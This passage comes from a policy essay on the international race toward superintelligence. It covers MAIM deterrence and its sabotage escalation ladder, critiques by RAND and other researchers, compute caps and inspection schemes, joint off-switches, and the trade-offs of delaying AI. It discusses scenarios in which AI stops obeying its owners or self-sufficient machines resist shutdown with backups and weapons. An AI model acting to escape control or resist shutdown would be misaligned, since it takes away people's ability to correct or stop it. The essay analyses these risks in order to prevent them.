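They worry that governments in a race would accept enormous risks. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. A government that accepted a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, because it thought falling behind was worse, would be taking a risk more than 30,000 times as large.

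MAIM has an escalation ladder, with spying at the bottom. The next step is secret sabotage that makes a training run fail or produce a poor model. Open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical attacks on the same sites, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary. At the top, a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a wider war.

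All of these steps put pressure on the people who build machines. Rivals try to change a government's decision about whether to continue a project, and they can do this without knowing what the AI values or whether it fears destruction. That is a great advantage over trying to deter a machine civilization. But MAIM only works while the AI needs human-run data centres and power stations. Sabotaging self-sufficient machines would mean attacking the machines themselves, and they could respond with backups, dispersal and weapons of their own.

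MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a large buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They suggest that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

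### Would sabotage work?

One objection is that the threat might not stop a determined government. Suppose it values being first at $1 trillion and the project costs $100 billion. If rivals had an 80% chance of wrecking the project, its expected return would still be $200 billion, twice the cost. Rivals would need a better than 90% chance to make the project a bad investment. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM could help even if the government kept going. The government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

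Red lines are also harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that a threat can work even if the red line is imprecise. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold.

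The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. Everyone can see when a country's power fails, but the share of a company's research that AI does rises gradually, and outsiders can't see it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a foreign spy might struggle to tell a lab where AI does 95% of the research from one where it does all of it.

Rivals could also look for the wrong signs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that counting chips and data centres would miss improvements in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government might miss such an advance and act too late, or misread a civilian cloud-computing project and attack for no reason.

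False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose a government watches 100 foreign AI projects, one of which is dangerous. If its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, they would raise on average about five false alarms and at most one real one. An attack based on a single alarm would therefore usually hit a harmless project.

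States may also have very little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja report that the researcher David Abecassis objects that a recursion could take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections are for months to years, and that inspections would help states agree on earlier red lines if waiting for the recursion itself would be too late.

A threatened state could spread its computers over many sites. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most advanced projects will stay exposed for now, because they depend on huge data centres that give off a lot of heat and on a fragile chip supply chain. They are probably right, but the threat of sabotage gives every state a reason to disperse its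 computers, so MAIM could gradually remove the vulnerability it relies on.

Escalation is probably the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state that sabotages an American project might risk nuclear retaliation, and that Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Mazarr and two colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage adds another danger, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a government that expected sabotage might mistake a software fault for an attack.

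*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that AI projects would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see their progress and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let developers do more with less equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades either. They hope it will push states towards inspections and agreements they can enforce.

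### Riding out the race

Other researchers want to make attacks on AI projects less attractive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND with Perry World House, Karl Mueller describes three ways to do this. A state can protect its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, perhaps by sharing technology. He stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, so a government might start a war to stop a superweapon that its rival was nowhere near building.

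Mazarr's plan combines reassurance with protection. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI development and make its society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, so no single moment would give either country total dominance. His plan would be much less convincing if recursive self-improvement produced a sudden jump.

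Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster however fast AI develops, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down.

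AGI Rideout could therefore reduce the risk of war between states, but it would not keep machines from pulling ahead of people. It might even make containment harder. Hidden, hardened data centres with spare power supplies would be difficult for a foreign government to disable, but also for their owners to retake if the AI inside stopped obeying. A government that wanted protection from both dangers would need an off switch that only its own officials could use.

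### Could rivals agree to hold back?

RAND has also built a mathematical model of the choice between speeding up AGI development and holding back. According to a RAND newsletter, the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, but they might also decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how the perceived risk of disaster could change whether two countries race or hold back. Suppose being first is worth 100 to a country and being second is worth nothing. If both hold back, they share the benefits and get 50 each. If at least one races, there is some chance of a disaster worth -200 to each country. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of being first.

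| What a country does | Average payoff if the chance of disaster is 5% | Average payoff if it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rival holds back | 85 | 25 |
| Holds back, as does its rival | 50 | 50 |
| Races, as does its rival | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| Holds back while its rival races | −10 | −50 |

If the chance of disaster is below about 17%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above that, each does better by holding back if the other also holds back, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. Convincing both governments that the danger is large could therefore make an agreement much easier to keep.

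Smith and colleagues saw a similar link between beliefs and choices in a separate RAND exercise about China reaching AGI first. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to act against China's progress.

### What would the limits be?

The most direct limit is a cap on how much computation developers may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is roughly a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, according to outside estimates.

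If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand chips would reach the cap in 29 days. At one kilowatt per chip, they would draw one megawatt, which a government could easily hide in an ordinary industrial building. But a run 1,000 times larger would take the same chips 79 years. Finishing it in a month would require a million chips and a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large reactor. Inspectors might therefore miss small violations but would have a good chance of noticing an attempt to get far ahead.

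A fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the cap could match GPT-4 in less than three years. The proposal therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police because a few people with laptops can do some of it. States would have to lower the cap over time or accept that it only slowed progress.

To verify the limits, the proposed coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, with inspectors on site at first. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions and visa bans. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI programs could eventually do some inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing company or military secrets. People would have to trust the inspecting AI, but it could be a fairly simple system that both sides had tested.

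Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, doubt that ordinary arms control would work. They say AI falls into a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses look so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's most valuable secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, and so easier to monitor, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. Even with such a cartel, a civilian system could still improve itself or run factories.

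States could also keep a joint off-switch for AI projects, an option Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Its value would depend on who could use it. Suppose two governments each have, independently, a 20% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of a false alarm each year.

| Who can order a shutdown | Chance that a real emergency brings no shutdown | Yearly chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
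| Either government | 4% | About 2% |
| Both governments together | 36% | 0.01% |

Either government should be able to order a shutdown if a mistaken one would cost a few days of business. But if hospitals and power grids have come to depend on the same computers, both governments may demand a veto, which would make the switch much less useful in an emergency. For a shutdown to remain a realistic option, the governments would have to ensure that essential services can run without advanced AI, and test this regularly.

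### What has anyone promised?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung urge the United States to put safety ahead of racing, both alone and in cooperation with others. They argue that a race could end with a rival in the lead, a war, or people losing control of AI altogether. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing too.

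American policy has gone the other way. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a September 2026 report that he thought a smart president would be enough to rein in AI. The month before, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen concerns human control of military AI. Even if both governments kept to it, they could still develop more capable AI as fast as they liked.

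A pause by a single developer also doesn't bind anyone else, and the developer can end it at any time. It may still be useful if the developer has found a specific fault and needs time to fix it. But if three equally advanced developers are racing and one stops for two months, the other two gain two months on it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that even governments would keep a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking.

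### What would limits cost?

The biggest drawback of delaying advanced AI might be that people would wait longer for its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. But losing control of AI could kill all eight billion people. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if people used the time to lower that risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

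Waiting could also be dangerous. In her chapter of the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Inspections, if states allowed them, would meet much of Kreps's concern without a faster race.

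Limits would also give a lot of power to whoever enforced them. An agency that tracked every advanced chip could decide which companies and countries used those chips. If it allowed one project to continue for research or defence, the people running that project could gain the dominance the limits were meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States might not want to freeze the present balance of power. Poorer countries could also object, because they would lose a chance to catch up. Sharing the benefits of approved AI systems might persuade some of them to join.

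Cheating would be most tempting near the end of a long agreement, when a small secret effort could go much further than at the start. A poorly designed pause could also end in a sudden jump in effective computing power. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a three-year ban on large training runs, and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, developers would restart with 216 times as much as before. That would make a peaceful bargain much harder to reach. To prevent it, an agreement would need to limit chip production and research as well as training runs, and lift its restrictions in small steps.

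### What would a delay buy?

How the capability gap changes depends on whether people postpone the machines' growth or slow it down. In the earlier example, people start with 100 times the machines' output and grow by 3% a year, while the machines double theirs every year, so the two reach parity in about seven years. If people stopped the machines from starting for five years, parity would come about five years later. If they instead held the machines to one doubling every two years, parity would take about 14 and a half years, and the machines would also pull ahead more slowly afterwards.

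The extra time would help most with work that stays slow however capable AI becomes. Utilities could replace vulnerable equipment, and governments could build up food stocks, test off switches and agree on red lines before a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* also counts having more time to work on unsolved technical problems as a benefit of deterrence. Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to control a dangerous system, and developers are six years from building it. A four-year delay would be enough if safety research continued at full speed. If the limits on AI development also deprived safety researchers of advanced models and halved their progress, the research would take twenty years and the delay would have to be fourteen.
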